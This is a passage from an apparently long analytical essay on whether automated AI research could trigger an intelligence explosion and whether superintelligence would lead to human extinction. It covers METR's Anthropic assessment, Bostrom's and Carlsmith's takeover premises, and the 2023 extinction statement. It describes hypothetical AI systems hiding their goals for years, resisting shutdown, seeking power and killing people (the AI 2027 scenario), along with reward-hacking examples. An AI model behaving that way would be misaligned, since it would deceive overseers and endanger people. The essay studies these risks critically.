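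### Experiments and training runs

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which require chips. A million automated researchers sharing the computing power available to a thousand human ones may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Eth and Davidson regard this as one of two major obstacles. The other is that training a new generation of AI can take months, however quickly its designers think.

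They answer that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so both can speed up along with everything else. This is partly right, but a company cannot use the same gain twice. If software becomes four times as efficient, the company can train a model as good as the last in one month instead of four, or train for four months again and get a much better one. An explosion requires better models in less time, so each gain has to be split between the two, and *r* has to be high enough for both.

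Eth and Davidson conclude that the obstacles would slow progress but might not stop an explosion. They wrote this in March 2025, when AI systems still struggled with long and poorly defined tasks, and nobody could yet observe what happened when AI did much of the research.

### How much of the research AI does

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes two views of researchers' use of AI as of January 2026. Some observers saw it as the first stage of Good's feedback loop, while others saw a minor change, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although AI could not yet improve itself recursively.

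Measurements at the time gave little sign of a feedback loop. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. A year later, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up by more than its earlier estimates implied, but could hardly say by how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

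The companies' own figures rose steeply during 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collected some of them. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

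Chan and colleagues argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands working at the frontier. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of progress into months or less. Eth and Davidson are co-authors, so the paper's agreement with the 2025 estimate is not independent support for it. But senior people at two leading AI companies also put their names to the possibility, which matters because ten years ago it was mostly philosophers who made the argument.

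The share of research that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up the whole. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took people as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. This is the simplest form of Thorstad's bottleneck. The true speedup could be higher, since AI also helps people with the work they still do.

Counting code raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the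 assumption about quality is a large one. Surveying staff is no better. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's survey of its employees provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Whether the models are improving faster is a better test than how much work AI does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applied this test with access that no outside group had had before. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the details. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined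 internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

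When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In the first case, the 1.9 estimate would be too high, since low early scores exaggerate later growth.

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so its contribution alone would have Anthropic moving about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and says that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important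 parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which someone would need to estimate *r*. METR disclosed the redactions, and it also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks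 with the company and declined it, which METR also disclosed, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

A one-point gain near the top of the index may also represent less progress than a one-point gain lower down. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks. Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

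The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down while METR was still working, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

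### A late arrival or a feedback loop

Anthropic's acceleration may have had an ordinary cause. After METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the industry had already been through a similar acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch's index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Around that time, developers began using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to train models to reason step by step. Nobody attributed the 2024 speedup to AI doing AI research, because the agents of the time were not good enough to do it.

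According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break in 2024 but one of about the same size in late 2025, with roughly steady progress before and after. Two companies each sped up once, at different times, so the two accelerations do not combine into a fourfold speedup at the leading edge of the field. The doubling at Anthropic might therefore be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving a year and a half later. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies are included, since their gain came earlier and is already part of the baseline.

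The best evidence against this reading comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, followed by progress at the earlier pace. He argues that METR's data on internal models rule this out, because they show progress still getting faster. Those data points helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. METR also saw private evidence about the cause and concluded that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration that remains. That conclusion deserves some weight, because METR had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic and had previously criticized its reasoning about the same risk. But a few recent points on a noisy graph are weak evidence, and the rest of the case is redacted.

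If reasoning training caused the jump, Anthropic's pace should stay about where it is in 2027 unless someone finds another improvement of that size. If research work done by AI caused it, the pace should rise again that year as Anthropic uses better models in its research.

### Claims that the evidence has overtaken

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi of the University of Tunis wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. El Louadi argued that progress had followed smooth trends with no inflection point, that human researchers had come up with every major advance, and that the cost of each improvement was rising when it should have been falling.

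The claim about inflection points was already doubtful when he made it, given the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024. His graph could not have shown an inflection point, because he calculated the line labeled as the observed trajectory from the growth of training compute, not from test results. His formula turns more compute into a smooth improvement, so the line would have looked the same however quickly algorithms improved. His evidence for rising costs has a similar flaw. He compares growing research budgets with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 percent.

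His statement that people supervised every step has become outdated faster than his other claims, since Anthropic says that AI now does a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. But he was describing sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and he is still right about that. METR found AI making research faster inside a company full of human researchers, but did not find it running the whole process.

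In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September, the computer scientist Newport (2026) says that AI companies have no idea how to build a superintelligence. Many key innovations are still missing, Newport argues, and larger language models alone will not supply them. The companies reply that their models will find what is missing, an answer Newport calls a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without the technical details.

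He is right that "the AI will work it out" is not an explanation, but it is a testable prediction. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI systems have written are some evidence for it, because proving a new theorem takes ideas that were not in the textbook. But new training methods are harder to test than proofs. Checking a proof in Lean takes little computing power, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. A new training method may look good on small models and fail on large ones, and finding out takes a great deal of computing power. Progress in mathematics therefore makes it more plausible that AI will produce the missing ideas, but it is less informative about how quickly anyone could identify the good ones.

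### From acceleration to explosion

METR measured an acceleration. An intelligence explosion requires each speedup to cause another, without more chips or people. Nobody has measured that, and a single doubling of speed could be the first of these speedups or the only one.

Ajeya Cotra takes the more alarming view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She begins by asking how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress.

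Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps contributing the same amount, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra gives a range of two to three times because the split and the size of the speedup are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally and holds the supply of experiments fixed, the labor input has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so today's researchers need a further boost to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at about ten times, which is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

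Anthropic's employees say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra thinks fits her estimate surprisingly well. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR gave little weight to the company's earlier staff survey. Her estimate also depends on METR's doubling being real and mostly due to AI. If nostalgebraist is right, researchers may be working only somewhat faster than before.

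Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation could equally be a reason to doubt an explosion. It takes ten times the labor to double the progress, so most of the extra labor is lost to diminishing returns and waiting for experiments. For the loop to sustain itself, each new generation of models has to add labor faster than those losses grow.

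In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, this puts *k* at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, where a chain reaction sustains itself at 1. A 10-point gain from human work would then lead to only about 1 to 2.5 more points from all later rounds of self-improvement combined. Naam still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

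He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since undermined this claim, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the loop's strength is harder to dismiss, though it relies on data from before the assessment. If AI did supply most of a doubling within a year, the loop was probably stronger than he thought, but even a loop several times stronger than his estimate could die out.

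Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these questions more carefully than anyone else in the dispute. Davidson, who with Eth had found an explosion plausible in 2025, breaks the loop into three links:

- **Better models have to supply more research labor.** He thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores brought a large increase in useful work.
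- **More labor has to produce more research, even when the supply of chips grows no faster.** Some economists hold that a shortage of computing power would cancel almost any gain in labor. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out that strong view. Computing power could still become the bottleneck a little later, which he always considered more likely, and some algorithms may only show their value in much larger training runs.
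- **More research has to produce better models.** He thinks this link is a little stronger than he believed, because part of the recent progress came from gains that turned out to be easy, such as those from reinforcement learning.

He adds that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should become more confident in the third link, because something else must explain it. That holds only if such easy gains keep coming, because a single good idea, such as reasoning training, can speed up progress once without changing the returns to later research.

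Davidson now expects the full automation of AI research much sooner than he did. He has raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion only moderately, and says it "still could go either way". The earlier date for automation is much easier to justify from METR's data than the higher chance of an explosion. Models can become able to do all of a company's research while *r* stays below 1, and progress would then jump to a higher speed and gradually slow. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and he doesn't think society could cope with that either.

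## From superintelligence to human extinction

A superintelligence need not harm anyone, and I. J. Good thought that humanity needed one to survive. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues from superintelligence to human extinction by adding three premises. The first is that the leading system gains a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody can stop it. The second, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that its final goals may be almost anything. The third, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that almost any final goal gives it reasons to keep running and to acquire resources. People would then die because they were in the way, or because the system had another use for the things that keep them alive.

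*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turns these premises into a story. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the bleaker of its endings. A superintelligent system waits until researchers believe they have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 the remaining people have become an obstacle, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest.

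During an intelligence explosion, an AI system could improve its successors by doing whatever research its owners requested, with no aim beyond the current task. But the system in *AI 2027* has to follow its own plan for years and hide it. This is the first step in the argument that requires AI to be an agent.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists three reasons to expect advanced AI systems to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are valuable, so companies will want to build them. Training may also produce them by accident. A system with some goals may also become more consistent in pursuing them, since conflicting choices waste effort. The commercial reason is the most convincing, because companies already sell agents that work for hours on one prompt. But an agent that spends a day fixing software for its owner is very different from one that pursues its own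 goal for years against its owner's wishes.

### Whether one system could get far enough ahead

A company, a government or the AI system itself could hold a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thinks the speed of takeoff largely determines whether anyone gets one. The leading project will probably finish its takeoff before the next one starts if takeoff lasts days, but several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it lasts decades.

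The growth equation used earlier for Bostrom's takeoff shows how much this matters. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, but one starts three months late. If recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent (*p* = 2), the late project has reached an intelligence of only 3.2 when the leader reaches 100. If recalcitrance stays constant, the late project is at 74, and if it rises as the square root of intelligence, at 97. A three-month lead is therefore overwhelming in an explosion but makes little difference in a slow takeoff, so anyone who doubts the explosion has about as much reason to doubt the decisive advantage.

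Even a large lead in intelligence may not bring power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it did not take over the world. Bostrom replies that human leaders hold back for reasons a machine might not share, such as fear of the consequences, disagreement among themselves and ambitions that a smaller success can satisfy. This answers only part of the objection, because the United States had few bombs at first and might well have failed if it had tried. Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, recalls arguing more generally that intelligence brings diminishing returns. A system that thinks a thousand times better than a general may not win a thousand times as many battles, since it still needs weapons and can't foresee every accident.

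According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that sums up both men's positions, Pinker regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity supplied by people as insurance against an apocalypse. His opponent Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects people to hand over control of that supply. In the *AI 2027* scenario, people welcome the factories, and the system starts killing people only after it can manage without them. AI's dependence protects people only while they run the supply chain, so it is a much better safeguard against a sudden attack than against one that follows years of automation.

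The usual answer to the point about rivals is that rival AI systems may not protect people. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design the successor that kills everyone. Real systems might not be able to strike such a bargain, and each might have more reason to expose the other than to cooperate. But anyone who relies on their rivalry has to explain why they would compete in a way that leaves people safe.

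Later versions of the argument therefore drop the single leader. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises, all dated to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
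4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. This grows until all of humanity has lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

This version doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant machine, so it is harder to refute than Bostrom's. A decisive advantage makes the fifth premise easier to believe, but many systems could also take power together, or people could gradually lose control without any system seizing it.

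### Pinker, Alexander and the machine's goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them, including people. He chose a silly goal on purpose. However intelligent the system is, it would conclude that paperclips aren't worth making only if it had some other value to judge them by.

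Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most doom scenarios preposterous, and his first example is the paperclip machine. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate on September 20. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and published the letter six days later. Alexander answered in October, and Pinker followed with a much longer essay in November.

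Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not determine what that end is, so there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want to rule anyone. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum discussion of a 2022 exchange, a commenter quotes him mocking the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

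Pinker's argument is very close to the orthogonality thesis, because he and Bostrom agree that intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker infers that a highly intelligent machine need not seek domination, while Bostrom infers that it need not be kind. Both conclusions follow, but neither establishes which goals a real system is likely to have. The commenters reply that Pinker overlooks instrumental convergence, since control could help a machine achieve its other goals even if it had no interest in domination itself.

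Pinker's other argument in the book is better. He says a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not be so stupid as to misunderstand an order for paperclips. Defenders of Bostrom usually answer that understanding an order is different from caring about it, since a swindler also understands what his victims want. That is true, but developers now train language models on a vast number of examples in which people reward them for doing what the user meant. When Bostrom wrote, it seemed that programmers might have to specify a machine's goal exactly. The danger of a badly worded goal has shrunk since then, though a system can still learn the wrong goal from its training.

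Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, starts with a different objection, Pinker's view that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that intelligence is not a quantity that can be extrapolated upward. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecasts, often without special training in each skill. He adds that psychologists have found a general factor of intelligence in rats, primates and people. He also reminds Pinker that they disagreed in 2022 about whether larger models would stop failing at simple sums about trophies on a table, which they did.

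Alexander has the better of this exchange. But it is about how capable machines will become, and a machine could be as capable as he expects and do exactly what it is told. On goals, Robbins reports that he thinks a machine can end up with aims its builders never intended. He is right about that too, as experiments with simple systems show. Thorstad describes several:

- Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head.
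- Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was. It turned the red brick on its end.
- An agent learned to open chests with keys in places where keys were scarce relative to its needs in training. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

These were simple systems in artificial settings, and the mistakes were harmless. Thorstad doubts that they tell us much about a language model that has read nearly everything people have written about right and wrong. He used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI that must cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands the problem but weak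 evidence of how it would act, since a system can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else during a long task that rewards a different result.

Researchers also disagree about how much misalignment would be fatal. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, present the position of Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. They think a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and they expect building one with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, answers that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". He thinks developers need safe behavior in the situations a system will actually face, and that they can get it without copying human values.

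Carlsmith's standard is much easier to meet, but the situations that matter include the first one in which a system could successfully take over. Developers can't test a system in that situation beforehand, because a system that failed the test would have taken over. They have to infer how it would behave from safer tests, and MIRI and Carlsmith disagree about how much to trust that inference.

### From useful to catastrophic

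Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why so many different goals would be dangerous. An AI can't finish any task once it is switched off. More computers, money and intelligence help with most tasks. If someone changes the system's goals, it will stop working toward the old ones. So an agent that plans ahead has reasons to protect itself and its goals, and to gather resources, even if nobody gave it those aims.

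Thorstad argues that this reasoning runs together three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

He accepts that power is useful for many goals. He writes that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want some power, but very few want to rule the world. The extinction argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but many writers defend only Goal Realization.

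A superintelligence could be misaligned without causing human extinction. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but that would not kill anyone. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. A system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so highly that enough progress on it would outweigh that harm. He finds no good argument that developers will build and release such systems.

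The distinction is correct, and it shows that instrumental convergence depends on the premise about goals. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values. Whether an AI would do the same depends on whether training has given it values that restrain it as his do, and whether those values hold when the potential gain is very large.

But his third claim may be stronger than the argument needs. It concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", while Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems seek power. If a single system could gain a decisive advantage, one misaligned system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If no system can get that far ahead, the others could help people stop a misaligned one, and a catastrophe would require a much larger share of systems to go wrong. The case for catastrophe is therefore strongest if takeoff is fast, but Thorstad also doubts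 that it will be.

### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Thorstad examines in detail. Turner's team models an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward. They define the power of a state as follows:

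**Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]**

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from state *s* onward if it acts as well as possible. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts it because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. The formula averages over the different rewards the states might have.

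Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in either or move between them. The three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order. The power of being shut down is 2, the average reward. In the room the agent can always choose the better of two states, so its power there is about 2.67. If the agent gives the distant future nearly full weight, entering the room is best in four of the six possible orders. With more states in the room, shutdown would be best even less often. Turner's team proves the general result that keeping more options open is better under most arrangements of the rewards.

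Thorstad objects to the conclusions drawn from the proof, not to the proof itself. Power here means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. The theorem also concerns avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without taking over the world.

He then supposes that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, the best of the ten is in Dreamland in 80 percent of the possible arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would now go to Dreamland. Either this is true and the danger is easy to remove, or it is absurd, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, and counting states is not a good way to predict what an agent will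 do.

This is his most damaging objection, because it uses the method's own reasoning against it. He adds that real goals do not come from shuffling rewards at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help. Training pushes an AI toward some goals and away from others, so researchers have to find out by experiment which goals it produces.

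Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that the concept is too unclear to have made real predictions about AI. This is too harsh on the modest version of the concept, because the claim that an agent with a goal may resist changes to that goal is clear enough to test.

### Intervening before it is too late

Even a system that would take over, given the chance, has to get the chance first. Swoboda and colleagues count the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" among the three most popular objections to AI existential risk. In outline it runs:

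1. An AI system has to pass through many stages before it could threaten humanity, such as training, testing, release and access to money, laboratories or weapons.
2. At each stage, people can notice a problem and stop or change the system.
3. If they can, they probably will.
4. So a system is unlikely to get far enough to threaten humanity.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. Before superintelligence, people can stop a training run or cut off a system's access, and a system that resisted would probably lose. Afterward, the checkpoints may not work in practice, because a superintelligence could foresee attempts to control it, exploit weaknesses that nobody knows about and persuade the people in charge to leave it running.

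So the argument works only if people use the early checkpoints, and step 3 is the weak one. People have to recognize the danger while the system is still weak enough to stop, but a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. People also have to be willing to act, which may mean giving up a profitable product while competitors keep theirs.

Speed matters here as well. Suppose inspectors examine a system every three months. In the fastest case in the earlier table, the system reaches ten times its original intelligence at month 9 and a hundred times within another month, well before the next inspection at month 12. With constant recalcitrance, the rise from ten to a hundred times takes 23 months, which leaves time for eight inspections. The checkpoints argument is a good reply to the claim that disaster is inevitable, and it is also a reason to create checkpoints that do not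 yet exist.

### Where the doubt lies

Put together, the route from superintelligence to extinction needs all of these premises:

1. **Some superintelligent systems are agents that pursue goals over long periods.** This is likely, because companies want such systems and already build simpler ones.
2. **Their goals can differ from what people intended.** This is close to certain. Orthogonality makes it possible, and experiments with simple systems show that it happens.
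3. **The difference is large enough that they would disempower humanity to get what they want.** No theorem or experiment has established this.
4. **One of them, or several together, becomes able to do it.** This is plausible after an intelligence explosion and much less so after a slow takeoff.
5. **People fail to stop them first.** This depends on how fast the systems improve and on what people do, so it is partly a matter of choice.
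6. **People die out as a result.** A system that controlled the world might leave them alive, which could still be an existential catastrophe but would not be extinction.

The third premise is the most doubtful, followed by the fourth. Carlsmith's estimates follow a similar pattern. In his 2021 report he gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones were true, for a combined probability of about 5 percent. The two lowest were for the premises that alignment is difficult and that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered everyone. He later raised the combined estimate to more than 10 percent. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

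None of these figures is a measurement, and the premises are not independent. A fast takeoff would make a decisive advantage more likely and leave people less time to intervene, so evidence for an intelligence explosion should make both the fourth and fifth premises more probable. It should raise the probability of the third much less, because that premise depends on what training puts into the system. The evidence on the third premise falls well short of justifying either MIRI's confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone or Pinker's confidence that most such scenarios are preposterous.

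## The 2023 extinction statement and later calls

The argument from superintelligence to extinction needs six premises, and people dispute most of them. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word warning about the same outcome that included no premises: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

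The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, as well as the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

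According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took them seriously. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to find the worry odd. Once Hinton's name is at the top of a public list, she knows that others share her worry, and they know that she knows. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organizers hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme. Because the statement was meant to change what people felt able to say, it is a poor source of arguments about the risks themselves.

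### What the sentence leaves open

The statement does not include a probability of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to an expected 8 million deaths, which many people would call a global priority. Someone who considers even that risk a priority can sign alongside someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain. The statement is compatible with both Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5 percent and MIRI's far more pessimistic view.

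The 2023 statement doesn't rank AI above or below pandemics and nuclear war, and its comparison with them is loose. A natural virus has no owner or purpose, while governments build nuclear weapons deliberately and a few people can order their use. Readers who fear that AI will spread out of control may think first of pandemics and see early detection as the remedy, while those who fear the people in charge of it may think of nuclear weapons, and of treaties and inspections. Most pandemics and many possible nuclear wars would also leave survivors, so the statement lists a risk of extinction alongside risks that would usually stop short of it. Unlike AI, neither of the other dangers comes from a product that companies sell to a mass market.

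DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day of publication that the signatories had not described the risks, their severity, the remedy or who should be responsible for it. Including any of these would have reduced the number of signatures. A call for a pause would probably have deterred the company heads, and a timetable would have divided the scientists. But without these details, a lawmaker who agreed with the whole statement still did not know what to do next.

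### The pause letter

Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Bengio signed this letter too, as did Elon Musk and, by early May, more than 27,000 others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not among the prominent signatories it lists.

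The letter frames AI as an agent much more strongly than the May statement does. It asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But two sentences later it says that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and it then calls for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models.

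The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" refers to nonhuman minds and also discusses institutions, while the May statement mentions neither. This fits poorly with the view that talk of AI as an actor draws attention away from companies and governments.

Although the Future of Life Institute's letter was specific, its organizers conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some signatories disagreed with parts of it. A signature on either document is weak evidence of the signatory's view on any particular point.

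### Whether "from AI" implies a rogue machine

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the May statement within a day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. They called "risk from AI" an ambiguous phrase that implies an autonomous rogue agent, and asked what had happened to the risks from people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner.

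The wording alone doesn't support their reading. In ordinary English, "from" marks a cause and doesn't imply intent, as in "deaths from alcohol". A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would create a risk of extinction from AI in this sense. Some of the surrounding material also points away from a rogue machine. DW reports that the center had just published a discussion of Bengio's views on how an AI might come to pursue dangerous goals. The main way he identified was a malicious person instructing it to do so. The others were a badly specified goal, harmful subgoals that the system adopts along the way, and a kind of evolutionary pressure toward selfishness.

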